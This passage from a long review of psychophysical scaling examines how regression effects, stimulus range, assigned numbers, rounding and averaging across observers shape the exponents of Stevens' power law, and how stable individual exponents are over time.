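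This correction is less secure than it looks. When other researchers added the observer's previous answer to the equation, the coefficient of the previous stimulus became negative, as if a loud tone made the next one seem quieter. DeCarlo and Cross showed that this reversal can arise even if the previous tone has no such effect on hearing. An observer who is using slightly high numbers now, perhaps because of a lapse of attention or a change of strategy, will probably still be doing so on the next trial. To estimate this drift from the previous answer, one must subtract the part that the previous stimulus explains, and this subtraction makes the coefficient of that stimulus negative.

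A pull towards the previous stimulus flattens the line and so lowers the exponent, but slow drift in the observer's numbers does not, because it is unrelated to which stimulus comes next. DeCarlo and Cross proposed an equation that contains both, so the size of the correction depends on how a researcher divides the effect between them.

### Why estimation and production give two slopes

In *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment* (1966), Stevens and Greenbaum showed that magnitude production regularly gives a larger exponent than its reverse, magnitude estimation. If observers' numbers measured sensation, the two methods should give the same exponent.

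In one experiment, ten people judged how long a noise lasted. For estimation, they heard noises of 0.3 to 7 seconds and gave each a number, with no standard. For production, the experimenter played a 3-second noise, called it 10, and read out numbers from 1 to 80. For each number, the observer held down a key for a time that seemed in proportion. The exponent for apparent duration was 0.87 by estimation and 1.20 by production. When a red light marked the time instead of a noise, the exponents were 0.93 and 1.16. Apparent duration therefore grew a little more slowly than clock time by estimation, but faster by production.

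Stevens and Greenbaum blamed the habit that also affects handgrip matches, of shrinking the range of whatever one controls. Take an observer whose real exponent is 1, and let all the adjustments cover only 80% of the correct range on a logarithmic axis:

1. In estimation, the experimenter controls the stimuli and makes them cover a hundredfold range, or 2 logarithmic units. The observer's numbers cover only 1.6 units, so the slope is 1.6/2, or 0.8.
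2. In production, the experimenter controls the numbers and makes them cover 2 units. The observer's stimuli cover only 1.6 units. With numbers still on the vertical axis, the slope is 2/1.6, or 1.25.

The same habit flattens one line and steepens the other, so neither gives the right exponent. Stevens and Greenbaum called this the regression effect, after the statistical rule that two imperfectly correlated variables have two lines of best fit, one for predicting each variable from the other.

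Random errors alone would not produce the gap between the slopes, because they would cancel out in the averages. Observers must also shift their answers towards the middle. This is sensible for someone unsure how long a noise lasted, because an unusually long impression is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. Harder tasks should then widen the gap, and they did. When people matched the brightness of a light to the loudness of a noise, the gap was larger if they had to wait more than 8 seconds between presentations than if they could see the light and hear the noise whenever they liked.

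Other causes probably contribute. Observers may avoid setting a noise painfully loud, and the equipment may not reach the levels they want. Stevens and Greenbaum also found the effect in matches between a tone and a noise, so it is not limited to numerical judgments. It does not depend on learning the range during the session either, because it appeared even when each person made only one judgment.

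To get a single exponent, they recommended the geometric mean of the two slopes, which in the example above is √(0.8 × 1.25), or 1. Unlike an ordinary average, the geometric mean gives the same result whichever variable is plotted on the vertical axis. One listener, K, had a loudness exponent of 0.4 by estimation and 0.9 by production. The geometric mean is 0.6, the exponent that the International Organization for Standardization recommended for engineers.

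Stevens and Greenbaum gave this agreement little weight. The averaging works only if the observer shrinks both ranges by the same proportion, and they thought it unlikely that errors in naming numbers and errors in turning a knob would cancel exactly. They concluded more cautiously that estimation gives a lower limit for the exponent and production an upper limit. By those limits, a 40-decibel rise could make a sound anywhere from 6 to 63 times as loud for K.

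### Category ratings

In category rating, the observer places each sound on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, so that each step up represents the same increase in loudness. In Marks' collection, the loudness exponents from interval tasks like this one were about half the size of those from ratio tasks and varied more, by about three to one.

A fixed rating scale limits the exponent. From 30 to 100 decibels, sound pressure grows about 3,160-fold. If a listener rates the quietest tone 1 and the loudest 7, the ratings grow only sevenfold, and a straight line between these points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.24. To reach Stevens' exponent of 0.60, the listener would need numbers up to about 126. Even a scale from 1 to 100 allows a slope of at most 0.57.

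A researcher can avoid this ceiling by treating the ratings as an interval scale, in which the 1 is an arbitrary starting point, and comparing the steps between ratings for tones of, say, 40, 60 and 80 decibels. With an exponent of 0.54, the median for ratio tasks, the step from 60 to 80 adds about 3.5 times as much loudness as the step from 40 to 60. With 0.27, the median for interval tasks, it adds 1.9 times as much. So the two kinds of task give different results even when the zero point is free to move.

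Stevens thought that the ratings were distorted, because people overrate differences that are easy to detect. The psychologist Norman Anderson held that rating scales can be valid if the experimenter takes enough care. Marks argued that both methods are valid but measure different things. A listener may call three sounds 1, 2 and 3, yet deny that the two differences are equal, because the second sounds more like the third than like the first. Marks thought that the listener had switched from judging how strong each sound is to judging how different the sounds are. In his view, each kind of judgment has its own power function, and the exponent for difference is usually about half the exponent for strength.

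The explanation most damaging to Stevens came from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum and a colleague, who argued that people compare two stimuli by subtraction whatever the instructions say. People asked for a ratio still judge the difference, but they convert it to a number on an exponential scale, where each further step of difference multiplies the answer by the same factor. On this theory, if each step doubles the answer, "four times as heavy" means only "two steps heavier". Birnbaum (1980) used data from nine experiments to compare this theory with one in which people use separate operations for differences and ratios, and the results strongly favoured a single operation. On that view, magnitude estimates and category ratings draw on the same information, and their exponents differ because people put it into numbers in different ways.

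### Changing only the numbers

In 1971 Baird, Kreindler and Jones, in *Generation of multiple ratio scales with a fixed stimulus attribute*, tested how much the assigned numbers alone could change an exponent. Eighty Dartmouth College students, in eight groups of ten, judged the same ten lines, which ranged from 0.81 to 25.12 inches. At first the researchers told every group only that the shortest line was 1, and the exponents were between 0.86 and 1.02, as expected for length. In the next phase, they also gave seven of the groups a number for the longest line, which was about 31 times as long as the shortest. The number was different for each group.

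| Number for the longest line | Exponent implied by the two labelled lines | Exponent from the group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 5.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 13.11 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 30.92 (the true ratio) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 97.06 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 956.24 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| 29,577 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| None (control group) | – | 1.00 |

The exponent for a single sense thus varied across most of the range that Stevens had found between brightness and electric shock. A defender of Stevens can fairly object that the students were following a hint, because the experimenters had told them that the numbers need not match the real lengths and that they should work out what relationship the experimenter had in mind. Their numbers are not evidence that the longest line looked 29,577 times as long as the shortest to anyone.

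The result is a bigger problem for the argument from straight lines. The students had to place eight intermediate lines themselves, and in five of the seven groups their answers still fell close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, while the two groups with the largest numbers produced curves. People who understand an instruction to judge ratios can therefore produce a power function with almost any exponent. In an ordinary experiment nobody announces the largest number, but observers may have their own idea of how large it should be. Baird and colleagues wrote the exponent as a fraction, with a quantity for the sense in the numerator and one for the observer's use of numbers in the denominator. MacKay's logarithmic model had led to a similar fraction.

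Examples in the instructions can also influence ratio judgments. Stevens' example of a tone that deserved a 70 gave observers a hint of how large the numbers might become. In later experiments, when different groups received different standards and examples, even how people ranked the ratios depended on their group. The ranking stayed the same when each observer worked through all the versions.

### Round numbers

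Observers use some numbers more often than others. Baird, Lewis and Romer, in *Relative frequencies of numerical responses in ratio estimation* (1970), counted the answers from several experiments, starting with 1,340 estimates of area by 75 people. The answers clustered on multiples of 10 and, to a lesser extent, of 5. For answers between 100 and 1,000, people mostly used multiples of 50 and 100. The pattern was the same for judgments of length and distance, and it also appeared in 1,760 estimates by 11 people who had no standard and chose their own numbers.

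Rounding turned out to have little effect on the averages. Suppose an observer has an exact value in mind and rounds it to the nearest 10. If the values in mind vary from trial to trial by more than about 5, some round up and some round down, and the average barely moves. Rounding distorts the average only when the answers are very consistent, because they can then all round the same way and shift it by almost half a rounding step. Stevens and Greenbaum found a case of this in a listener who called the faintest noise 1, far from the line through his other answers. They suggested letting observers choose different starting numbers, so that the round numbers fall on different stimuli.

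### A misunderstanding of the scale?

Mertens and colleagues asked in 2021 whether people understand the response scale. If the standard is called 10, fainter stimuli must get numbers between 0 and 10, while stronger ones can get any number above 10. A light ten times as bright as the standard should get 100, and one a tenth as bright should get 1. Someone who thinks in differences may feel that these answers don't match, because 100 is 90 above the standard and 1 is only 9 below it. Such a person will give numbers that are too far from 10 for dim lights and too close to 10 for bright ones.

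To test this, they had twenty people in Heidelberg judge eight grey rectangles, from a tenth to ten times the luminance (the physical strength of the light) of a standard. Each person did the usual task and a reversed one in which darker rectangles got larger numbers. If people had judged ratios, the two sets of answers would have been mirror images. Instead, answers for bright rectangles were more extreme in the reversed task, where they had to fit between 0 and 10, and answers for dark rectangles were less extreme. People seem to exaggerate when they use numbers below the standard's, whichever stimuli those numbers describe.

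Two further experiments removed the numbers below 10. Observers said whether the rectangle was brighter or darker than the standard, then gave a number above 10 for how much, so "twice as dark" was 20. For brightness, with 34 people, the exponent rose from 0.44 with the usual method to 0.55 with the new one. For the redness of coloured rectangles, with 36 people, it fell from 1.99 to 1.73. Asking the brighter-or-darker question before an ordinary magnitude estimate left the exponent almost unchanged, at 0.42, so the question alone did not cause the rise.

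Mertens and colleagues interpret these results as both exponents moving closer to 1, which would mean that the usual method exaggerates the curvature of the power law. But the uncertainty ranges of the exponents overlapped in both experiments, and the direction of the change for brightness depends on how one fits the curve. Mertens and colleagues fitted it to the answers themselves, so large numbers had the most influence. Stevens fitted straight lines to logarithms, which give dim and bright stimuli equal weight. The two response methods agreed about bright rectangles, but the usual method gave dark ones much lower numbers. Its answers therefore cover a wider ratio, and a line through their logarithms should be steeper than the new method's. That would reverse the order of the fitted exponents, which were 0.44 for the usual method and 0.55 for the new one.

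The treatment of zeros also makes the size of the effect uncertain. Some observers answered 0, which has no logarithm, so Mertens and colleagues replaced it with 0.001. This affected 5.7% of the trials in the redness experiment. The average answer for the least red rectangle was 0.137 by the usual method and 3.8 by the new one. The replaced zeros may have enlarged this 28-fold gap, although the main analyses gave similar results without them. The new method removes the crowded part of the scale, but people still have to think in ratios because it asks them whether something is "twice as dark". The results therefore show that the response format affects the answers, but not which exponent is right.

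### Doing without a standard

Stevens dropped the standard to remove its influence. Jozef Zwislocki and Goodman, at Syracuse University, went further. In *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes* (1980), they argued that people match numbers to the strength of sensations on a fixed scale, which they acquire before the age of 6 and keep. Their method, absolute magnitude estimation, has no standard or modulus. The observer judges each stimulus on its own and gives it the number that seems as large as the stimulus seems strong. If they are right, the observer's numbers have a fixed unit as well as a true zero, and a tone that gets a 5 should still get a 5 when the rest of the experiment changes.

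The theory therefore predicts that the first stimulus and the stimulus range should make no difference, and that estimation and production should agree. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, had 40 students judge the areas of triangles using instructions much like Zwislocki and Goodman's, and varied which sizes each group saw first. Two of the groups judged the same ten triangles, but one began with the smaller five and the other with the larger five. On average, the group that began with the smaller triangles gave numbers 3.4 times as large as the other group's.

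This could be compatible with a ratio scale, because people who choose their own unit can differ by a constant factor without changing the exponent. But the exponents changed too. For both small and large triangles, the slope was steeper in the group that saw that set first (0.68 against 0.53 for the small set). In a second experiment, with 20 students and wording still closer to the original, the order again shifted the numbers. Foley and colleagues suggested that people start near the middle of the range of numbers they have in mind, to leave room for larger and smaller stimuli, and then try to stay consistent with their first answers.

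They also re-examined Zwislocki and Goodman's own loudness data, reading the values off the published graphs. Production gave a slope about twice as steep as estimation. The average number for an 80-decibel tone ranged from about 17 to about 80, depending on which tone a group had heard first. The most telling data came from two groups of listeners who switched between quiet tones (6 to 54 decibels) and loud tones (30 to 78 decibels). Both ranges were 48 decibels wide.

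| Session | Group that began with quiet tones | Group that began with loud tones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet: 0.79 | Loud: 0.55 |
| 2 | Loud: 0.55 | Quiet: 0.60 |
| 5 | Loud: 0.63 | Quiet: 0.52 |
| 6 | Quiet: 0.80 | Loud: 0.51 |

Loudness grows faster close to the threshold, which could explain why quiet tones gave the steeper slope in the first session. It cannot explain why the same quiet tones gave a slope of 0.80 in one group and 0.52 in the other, or why the loud tones gave the steeper slope in session 5. The groups contained different people, which may account for part of the gap. But between sessions 2 and 5, each group's slope moved back towards its session 1 value (from 0.55 to 0.63 in one group and from 0.60 to 0.52 in the other), even though its tones stayed the same.

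Other studies also found problems when there was no standard. Fagot and Pokorny, who had found a way to correct for the standard, reported a larger problem with magnitude estimation without one, because the exponents depended strongly on whether the lower or upper part of the stimulus range was used. Cross found the influence of the previous trial in an experiment with neither a standard nor a modulus. Mertens and colleagues think that dropping the standard cannot remove the misunderstanding they describe, because observers who choose their own first number then have to place everything else above or below it.

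Zwislocki answered such evidence by arguing that physical laws, too, hold only under stated conditions. He held that one set of conditions in which an absolute scale appears is enough to show that it exists, and that failures under other conditions prove little. Foley and colleagues partly accepted this principle, but they got a different result under nearly the same conditions as Zwislocki and Goodman. They proposed to stop looking for a context-free procedure and instead add context terms to the power law until it could predict the numbers people give across many procedures.

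## Individual observers and group averages, 1963 to 1983

Nearly all the exponents in these disputes came from group averages. Stevens began averaging across observers in the summer of 1953. Bernasconi and Seri (2016), in *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?*, quote his later recollection that he had no assurance it was proper to combine different observers, but was persuaded by the agreement among the first few. Averaging is safe if every observer follows a power law, because the geometric mean of their judgments then follows one too. But a group's average can form a straight line on logarithmic axes even if no individual observer's judgments do.

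### Curved individuals, straight averages

In 1963 Pradhan and Hoffman showed with weights that a group's average can fit a power law when individuals' answers do not. For *Effect of spacing and range of stimuli on magnitude estimation judgments*, they used a narrow range of weights and a wide range with five different spacings, and plotted a separate curve for each of six people. On the narrow range, nobody's answers departed detectably from the straight line that a power law gives on logarithmic axes. On the wide range they often did, and for three of the six people the lower part of the curve was steeper than the upper part. Yet the group's curve did not differ significantly from a straight line, and it was straighter than the curve of any person whose answers were significantly bent. Pradhan and Hoffman called the power function "an artifact of grouping". The result on the narrow range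 is weak evidence for the law, because a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight.

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and his colleague Mo published a similar study of heaviness and loudness in 1965. Each point on a person's curve was the average of 100 judgments against a fixed standard. Bernasconi and Seri read the data off the published graphs and found that most people's curves flattened as the stimulus rose towards the standard. Most steepened again just above the standard, and a few flattened a second time near the top.

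In *Variability of magnitude estimates* (Green and Luce, 1974), six undergraduates judged the loudness of 20 tones, from 32.5 to 80 decibels, by typing numbers on a teletype. The experimenters assigned the number 100 to a standard tone, which the students could replay at any time. Each student judged each tone between 80 and 300 times. All six curves roughly followed a power function but deviated from it by as much as 5 decibels. At Stevens' exponent of 0.3 for sound energy, a 5-decibel deviation changes the number by a factor of about 1.4. Every curve also had a kink at the standard. The students' exponents ranged from 0.15 to 0.55, so a 40-decibel increase multiplied the numbers by about 4 for the student with the lowest exponent and by about 160 for the student with the highest.

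Because of the kink, Green and Luce repeated the experiment without a standard. This time the exponents were closer together, from 0.18 to 0.35, but the curves still departed systematically from power functions. Green and Luce advised researchers not to average over observers unless they already know the form of the individual curves, because averaging can distort that form.

Green and Luce supposed that an observer judges each tone against the one before, so they plotted the ratio between successive answers against the ratio between the two tones. For individuals, these ratios lay considerably closer to a power function than the ordinary averages did. But each point combined all pairs of tones that were the same number of decibels apart, whether quiet or loud. If someone's numbers grow too slowly among quiet tones and too fast among loud ones, this pooling hides the bend, much as averaging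 over people does. Green and Luce pooled the pairs because they could see no trend with loudness. That is a fair defence, but it is hard to reconcile with the bends in the ordinary averages from the same trials.

In a third experiment, the same six people heard two tones at a time and judged their ratio directly. Two of them gave about the same results as before. The other four produced curves that flattened like those from category ratings, so the shape of an individual's curve also depended on the task.

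### How averaging straightens a curve

Two invented observers can show the effect. Both judge five tones, and both call the middle one 10.

| Tone (decibels) | Observer A | Observer B | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 70 | 21.8 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| 80 | 56.2 | 28.2 | 39.8 |

A step of 10 decibels multiplies A's number by 1.5 at the quiet end and by 2.6 at the loud end. For B it is the other way round. Neither follows a power law, yet the averages double at each step and lie on a straight line with an exponent of 0.60 for sound pressure. If x is the logarithm of the pressure relative to the 60-decibel tone, the two observers' answers are

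A: log N = 1 + 0.6x + 0.15x²

B: log N = 1 + 0.6x − 0.15x²

and taking the mean removes the squared terms.

Bernasconi and Seri prove more generally that if a researcher fits a squared term to each person's data, the squared term in the averaged data is the average of the individual ones. Averaging therefore cancels bends in opposite directions but keeps a bend that everyone shares.

Their other result does not require people to bend in opposite directions. Let r be the average correlation between the individual curves and a straight line, J the number of observers, and ρ the correlation between any two observers' curves. If the observers' answers are about equally spread out, then

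correlation of the averaged curve with a straight line = r × √(J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ))

Since ρ cannot be more than 1, the square root is at least 1, and averaging never makes the line look less straight. In the example, r is 0.989 and ρ is 0.957, so the square root is 1.011 and the averaged curve has a correlation of 1.000. Averaging also shrinks deviations peculiar to one person, such as a wobble at a particular loudness.

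The results for the tones in Green and Luce's first experiment match what the formula predicts. The six individual correlations range from 0.981 to 0.997 and average 0.989, while the averaged answers have a correlation of 0.998, higher than any individual's. But five of the six people's curves shared a bend, with the slope falling over most of the range, and the sixth person's curve was not enough to cancel it. The averaged curve is therefore also bent, despite its high correlation.

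### What the fitted exponent measures

A computer will fit a straight line to a bent curve without complaint, and the slope of that line then goes into the literature as the exponent. By the ordinary rules of regression, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the log answers and divided by the spread of the log stimuli. Bernasconi and Seri approximate the ratio of the two spreads from the shape of the true curve, which gives

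fitted exponent ≈ correlation of the curve with a straight line × slope of the curve at the middle of the range × a correction for bending

For observer A, all five tones together give an exponent of 0.60. The three quietest give 0.45, which is A's slope at 50 decibels, and the three loudest give 0.75, which is A's slope at 70 decibels. A judges loudness the same way throughout, and the exponents differ only because the middle of the range changes.

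Bernasconi and Seri checked the formula on the Green and Luce data by fitting an exponent to each set of six neighbouring tones and comparing it with the slope of the smoothed average curve. The two agreed very well. The check is not demanding because, as they point out, the smoothing method itself estimates slopes by fitting short lines.

The formula also predicts that the exponent will depend on where the standard lies, as Engen and Levy had found. Individual curves tend to be steeper in a stretch below the standard, so the exponent should be larger when the middle of the stimulus range lies below the standard. This fits only part of the evidence, because Engen and Levy found smaller exponents with a standard near the top of the range, well above the middle, than with a standard in the middle. The jump that Fagot and Pokorny proposed would explain smaller exponents when the standard is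 near either end of the range.

Bernasconi and Seri attribute the range effect mainly to the first factor, because a wider range takes in more of the bends and so lowers the correlation. The correlation did rise when they cut the 1965 data into shorter stretches, though by very different amounts for different people. But this can't be the main cause, because with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 the first factor lowers the exponent by only 1 or 2%, and range effects are often larger. The correction for bending can change the exponent more. For a hypothetical observer C, whose curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends (log N = 1 + 0.6x − 0.1x³), five tones spread over 20 decibels give an exponent of 0.58 and five tones spread over 40 decibels give 0.52, while the correlation stays above 0.998 in both cases.

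An observer like A or B, whose curve bends the same way along the whole range, shows no range effect if the middle of the range stays fixed. This may be why the evidence for individuals is mixed. Pradhan and Hoffman's six people did not show the effect, and in 1980 Green, Luce and Smith found only a slight but systematic fall in the exponent as the range widened.

### How little a high correlation proves

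Researchers have often cited a correlation close to 1 as evidence for the power law. The 1965 data bend visibly, yet 10 of the 12 individual correlations lie between 0.985 and 0.995. Observer A's correlation is 0.989, although A's exponent rises from 0.38 at the bottom of the range (40 to 50 decibels) to 0.83 at the top (70 to 80).

A correlation of 0.99 is poor for data this precise. According to Green and Luce, single judgments scatter by 20 to 30% around their mean, so the average of 100 independent judgments should be off by only 2 or 3%. If an observer has a true exponent of 0.60 and hears tones spanning 40 decibels, that much error leaves the correlation above 0.999, and the rest of the shortfall comes from curvature.

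The correlation is high mainly because the answers rise with the stimulus, and power functions fit almost any rising curve well. Even an observer who ignores ratios can produce a high correlation. Suppose somebody hears nine tones, 4 decibels apart, and counts up from 2 to 10 as they get louder. The best-fitting power function has an exponent of 0.41 and accounts for 95% of the variance in the logarithms of the answers. If the same person counts from 40 to 48, the fit is almost perfect and the exponent is 0.05.

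Martha and Robert Teghtsoonian, psychologists at Smith College, ran two loudness experiments, reported in *Consistency of individual exponents in cross-modal matching* (1983), in which they chose the number for the first tone. Five of the observers seemed to add the same amount for each step up in loudness, whatever the first number was. Their exponents looked normal when the first number was small but fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 when it was large. All five would have passed a goodness-of-fit test, but comparing the slopes in the lower and upper halves of the range, or testing for a squared term, would catch many such cases.

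Other researchers thought that individuals do follow power functions. Ekman and colleagues credited the Swedish psychologist Künnapas with the first confirmation in single observers, in 1958, and Robert Teghtsoonian wrote in 1973 that there was now considerable evidence that the law was not an artefact of pooling. *Consistency of individual exponents in cross-modal matching* (Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian, 1983) added to that evidence. In one of its experiments, students matched numbers to the loudness of tones, and line lengths to the brightness of a disc of light. A power function accounted on average for about 90% of the variance in a student's log numbers and 84 or 85% for the lines. This fit is impressive for untrained people who had no standard to refer to and judged each stimulus only once in a session.

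The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Green and Luce had pointed out that one or two answers per stimulus vary too much to rule out a power function, even a wrong one. The Teghtsoonians also replaced anyone for whom the function accounted for less than 70% of the variance. They tested 156 students to end up with 120 for loudness and 100 for brightness. Some of the students they replaced may have been careless, but the published fits describe only those who met the 70% criterion.

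Averages can also hide how individual observers use numbers. Curtis, Attneave and Harrington, in *A test of a two-stage model of magnitude judgment*, tested Attneave's idea that an observer's numbers grow as a power of the sensation instead of in proportion to it. The pooled judgments of weight fitted fairly well with Stevens' assumption that the numbers rise in a straight line with sensation, but individual observers departed from it significantly.

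### Does a person keep the same exponent?

In 1972 Luce argued that differences between people set sensation apart from physical measures, which are related to one another in the same way no matter who takes the readings. If one person's loudness exponent is several times another's, sensation has no such fixed relation to sound energy, and each observer is like an instrument with its own calibration. This argument assumes that each person's exponent is stable over time. If it changes from day to day, it reflects something about the day rather than a lasting property of the observer.

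The first results supported Luce. Logue (1976), in *Individual differences in magnitude estimation of loudness*, tested 22 people twice, 11 weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.59 between their first and second exponents. But when the Teghtsoonians had people judge the areas of circles in 1971, the correlation was 0.8 if the second session followed immediately, 0.4 after an hour and zero after 11 weeks. Those groups had only 9 to 12 members, and in 1974 Engelund and Dawson still found significant correlations after a week.

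For the new study, Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian gave students booklets of nine lines, from 0.5 to 29.7 centimetres long, and asked them to write a number for the length of each. The students judged the lines again after an interval, not having been told there would be a second session.

| Time between sessions | Number of people | Correlation between a person's two exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 minutes | 79 | 0.36 |
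| 40 minutes to 1 hour | 52 | 0.55 |
| 1 day | 70 | 0.35 |
| 1 week | 83 | 0.09 |

The average exponent was 0.98 in both sessions, but an observer's exponent in the first session was almost no help in predicting their exponent a week later.

A correlation can also vanish because the exponents are badly measured. The Teghtsoonians estimated the error in each person's exponent at about 0.04 or 0.05, a third of the spread between people, so there were real differences between people within a session. Steady forgetting still does not fully explain the table, because the correlation is lower after a few minutes than after an hour. With groups of this size, the drop from 0.35 to 0.09 could be chance, but the drop from 0.55 is very unlikely to be.

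For loudness, however, the correlation between a student's two exponents was about 0.65, and it was no lower after a week than after a few minutes, in keeping with Logue's result. The Teghtsoonians suspected that the students were remembering their numbers. Most people have judged many lengths, which might interfere with their memory of a particular set of lines, but hardly anyone has put numbers to tones before, so the first set of answers would stay distinct.

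To test this, the experimenters changed the modulus, the number they assigned to the first tone. Students judged nine tones over a 32-decibel range, then immediately judged them again with a different modulus. The change meant they could not repeat their earlier numbers, but someone with a lasting exponent could still give the same ratios. The correlation between the two exponents fell to 0.02 in one experiment with 32 people and to 0.27 in a replication with 35, neither reliably different from zero.

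About six students worked around the change by multiplying their earlier numbers by 10 or 100. One gave exactly ten times the earlier answer for six of the nine tones. Excluding these students and the five who added equal steps did not affect the result.

The imposed numbers also increased the variance of the students' exponents, to about twice its earlier value in one session and more than three times in the other. Extra scatter lowers a correlation even if the lasting differences between people are intact. The Teghtsoonians therefore looked at the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of exponents vary together and is not reduced by scatter alone. It had fallen from 0.018 to 0.008. With the original amount of scatter, this would have given a correlation of 0.32, which is significant in a sample of 67. Some differences between people therefore do seem to last, and they account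 for about a tenth of the variance.

If lasting differences came from a general habit of stretching or squeezing whatever scale a person is using, someone with a high exponent for loudness should also have a high one for brightness. The correlation between the two exponents was 0.18, too low to distinguish from zero. Stanley Rule and R. P. Markley had reported in 1971 that a person's exponents for circles and for numbers of dots correlated at about 0.8 when the person judged both by number or both by handgrip. Exponents from number judgments correlated with those from handgrip at only −0.1 to 0.3. Rule and Markley took this as evidence of personal habits in responding, but the same pattern would appear if people remembered the responses they had given a few minutes earlier.

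The Teghtsoonians also cite contrary evidence from Rhona Hellman, who found a correlation of 0.95 for seven listeners over 4 to 6 weeks, though not after 6 months. Miśkiewicz (1990), in *Individual loudness functions obtained by absolute magnitude estimation*, concluded from six listeners that numerical estimates of loudness are unique to each observer. Both samples are small, and a correlation between sessions cannot distinguish a lasting trait from remembered answers unless the experimenter prevents listeners from recalling their earlier answers.

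The same doubt applies to the experiments that had revealed the individual curves. Green and Luce's students practised for several hours and then judged each tone at least 80 times, so they could have settled into a personal set of answers. In 1981 King and Lockhead showed that people who get feedback can learn to give assigned numbers to as many as 30 tones only 1 decibel apart, even when the numbers are far from those they would have chosen. The bends in a well-practised observer's curve may therefore come partly from learned answers. The Teghtsoonians recommended testing this by changing the modulus in an experiment of this kind, but had not yet done so.

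## Poulton and Teghtsoonian on why range predicts the exponent, 1967 to 1997

In 1967 Poulton compared the exponents that Stevens had published from group averages with the stimulus range of each experiment, the ratio of its strongest stimulus to its weakest. He included the 21 kinds of sensation for which Stevens' laboratory had published adequate data. Electric shock had the narrowest range, threefold, and the largest exponent, 3.5, while a patch of light had a millionfold range and the smallest exponent, 0.33.

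Poulton measured the pattern with Kendall's tau, a correlation that uses only the order of the values. Take any two of the 21 senses and ask whether the one with the wider range also has the larger exponent. Tau is the share of pairs in which it does, minus the share in which it does not. Poulton reported a tau of −0.60, so in about four pairs out of five the sense with the wider range had the smaller exponent. (Counting the pairs in his printed table gives about −0.65.)

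He then squared tau and concluded that the stimulus range accounted for 36% of the variance in the exponents. Squaring gives a share of variance for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, but not for tau, which depends only on the order of the values. If the exponent for shock were 35 instead of 3.5, tau would be the same, although shock would then account for nearly all the variance.

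The share of variance that range accounts for also depends on the curve one fits. In Poulton's table, a straight line fitted to the exponents against the logarithm of the range accounts for about a third of the variance. A line fitted against the reciprocal of that logarithm accounts for 82%. Poulton's figure of 36% is close to the first result by luck, and it greatly understates how well the range can predict the exponent.

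### The strongest sensations people could imagine

Poulton also compared the exponents with judgments from outside the laboratory. If an exponent measures how fast a sensation grows, it should help to predict how strong the sensation can become:

log(top sensation) = exponent × log(top stimulus)

He could not fill in the last term because the units of different stimuli are arbitrary. He asked, for example, whether lengths should be in microns or light years. But he expected at least some association between the exponents and the strongest sensations people reported.

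Poulton asked 305 people, in separate groups of 34 to 44, to write down one number. One group gave the number that represented the severest electric shock they could experience, another the loudest noise, and another the strongest smell of coffee. The instructions mentioned no standard, no range of stimuli and no set of numbers. Most of the volunteers were housewives, and none had judged sensations for an experiment before. One answered "infinity" and another 10 to the power 100. He left both answers out of his geometric means, but such answers hardly affect the medians.

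| Sensation | Stevens' exponent | Median number for the strongest sensation |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 3.50 | 1,070 |
| Loudness | 0.60 | 740 |
| Brightness | 0.33 | 350 |
| Warmth | 1.50 | 200 |
| Cold | 1.00 | 100 |
| Hardness | 0.80 | 100 |
| Roughness | 1.50 | 49 |
| Smell of coffee | 0.55 | 42 |

Shock has the largest exponent and the largest top number, but among the other senses the two are only weakly related. Tau was 0.15. Excluding ties, 15 pairs of senses had the same order on both measures and 11 had opposite orders.

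To check whether people were writing down numbers almost at random, Poulton split each group in two. The order of the senses in one half agreed fairly well with the order in the other (tau = 0.55). He also had 146 other people compare the senses directly. By 24 votes to 4, they thought the most severe shock would be more intense than the brightest light, and by 21 to 5 more intense than the greatest warmth. They split 15 to 15 between the brightest light and the loudest noise. These results agree with the medians in the table, so unreliable answers probably do not explain the low correlation.

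Poulton considered two other explanations. The size of an exponent might depend only on the experimenter's choices, or the top stimuli of everyday life might differ so much between senses that they outweighed the influence of the exponents. He saw no way to test the second explanation because the top stimuli could not be sensibly compared. In either case, he argued, the exponents would predict less outside the laboratory than they seemed to.

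### A fixed span of numbers

In the simplest account of how an experimenter's choices could produce these exponents, observers use a similar range of numbers in every experiment. Suppose that a person considers answers from 1 to 30 reasonable and spreads them over whatever stimuli are presented. If the stimuli cover a tenfold range, the slope on logarithmic axes is log 30 / log 10, or 1.48. If they cover a thousandfold range, it is 0.49. The exponent is then the logarithm of the response range divided by the logarithm of the stimulus range, regardless of which sense is tested.

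According to Rubin's *Frequency of occurrence as a psychophysical continuum* (1976), Poulton argued in 1968 and 1975 that a range effect of this kind is enough to explain the value of the exponent. His 1968 paper set out six models for magnitude estimation. Fagot and Pokorny cite it and his 1979 paper on the same subject for the finding that stimulus range and trial order affect magnitude estimates with or without a standard.

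Poulton's 1967 paper lists influences on the exponent other than range, including the first stimulus or standard, the distance from it to the next stimulus, the modulus and the set of numbers that the observer may use. He thought nobody could decide whether the exponents came entirely from such choices until someone had measured each effect, singly and in combination, for each sense. The data in his own table support this caution, because a fixed span of numbers cannot by itself explain why exponents differ when the stimulus ranges are similar. Four of Stevens' experiments used almost the same range, about tenfold, and found exponents of 1.00 for cold, 1.10 for pressure on the palm, 1.45 for heaviness and 1.70 for handgrip. The ranges for the length of a line and for the width between finger and thumb were both about 28-fold, but the exponents were 1.0 and 1.3.

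### Teghtsoonian's constant span of sensation

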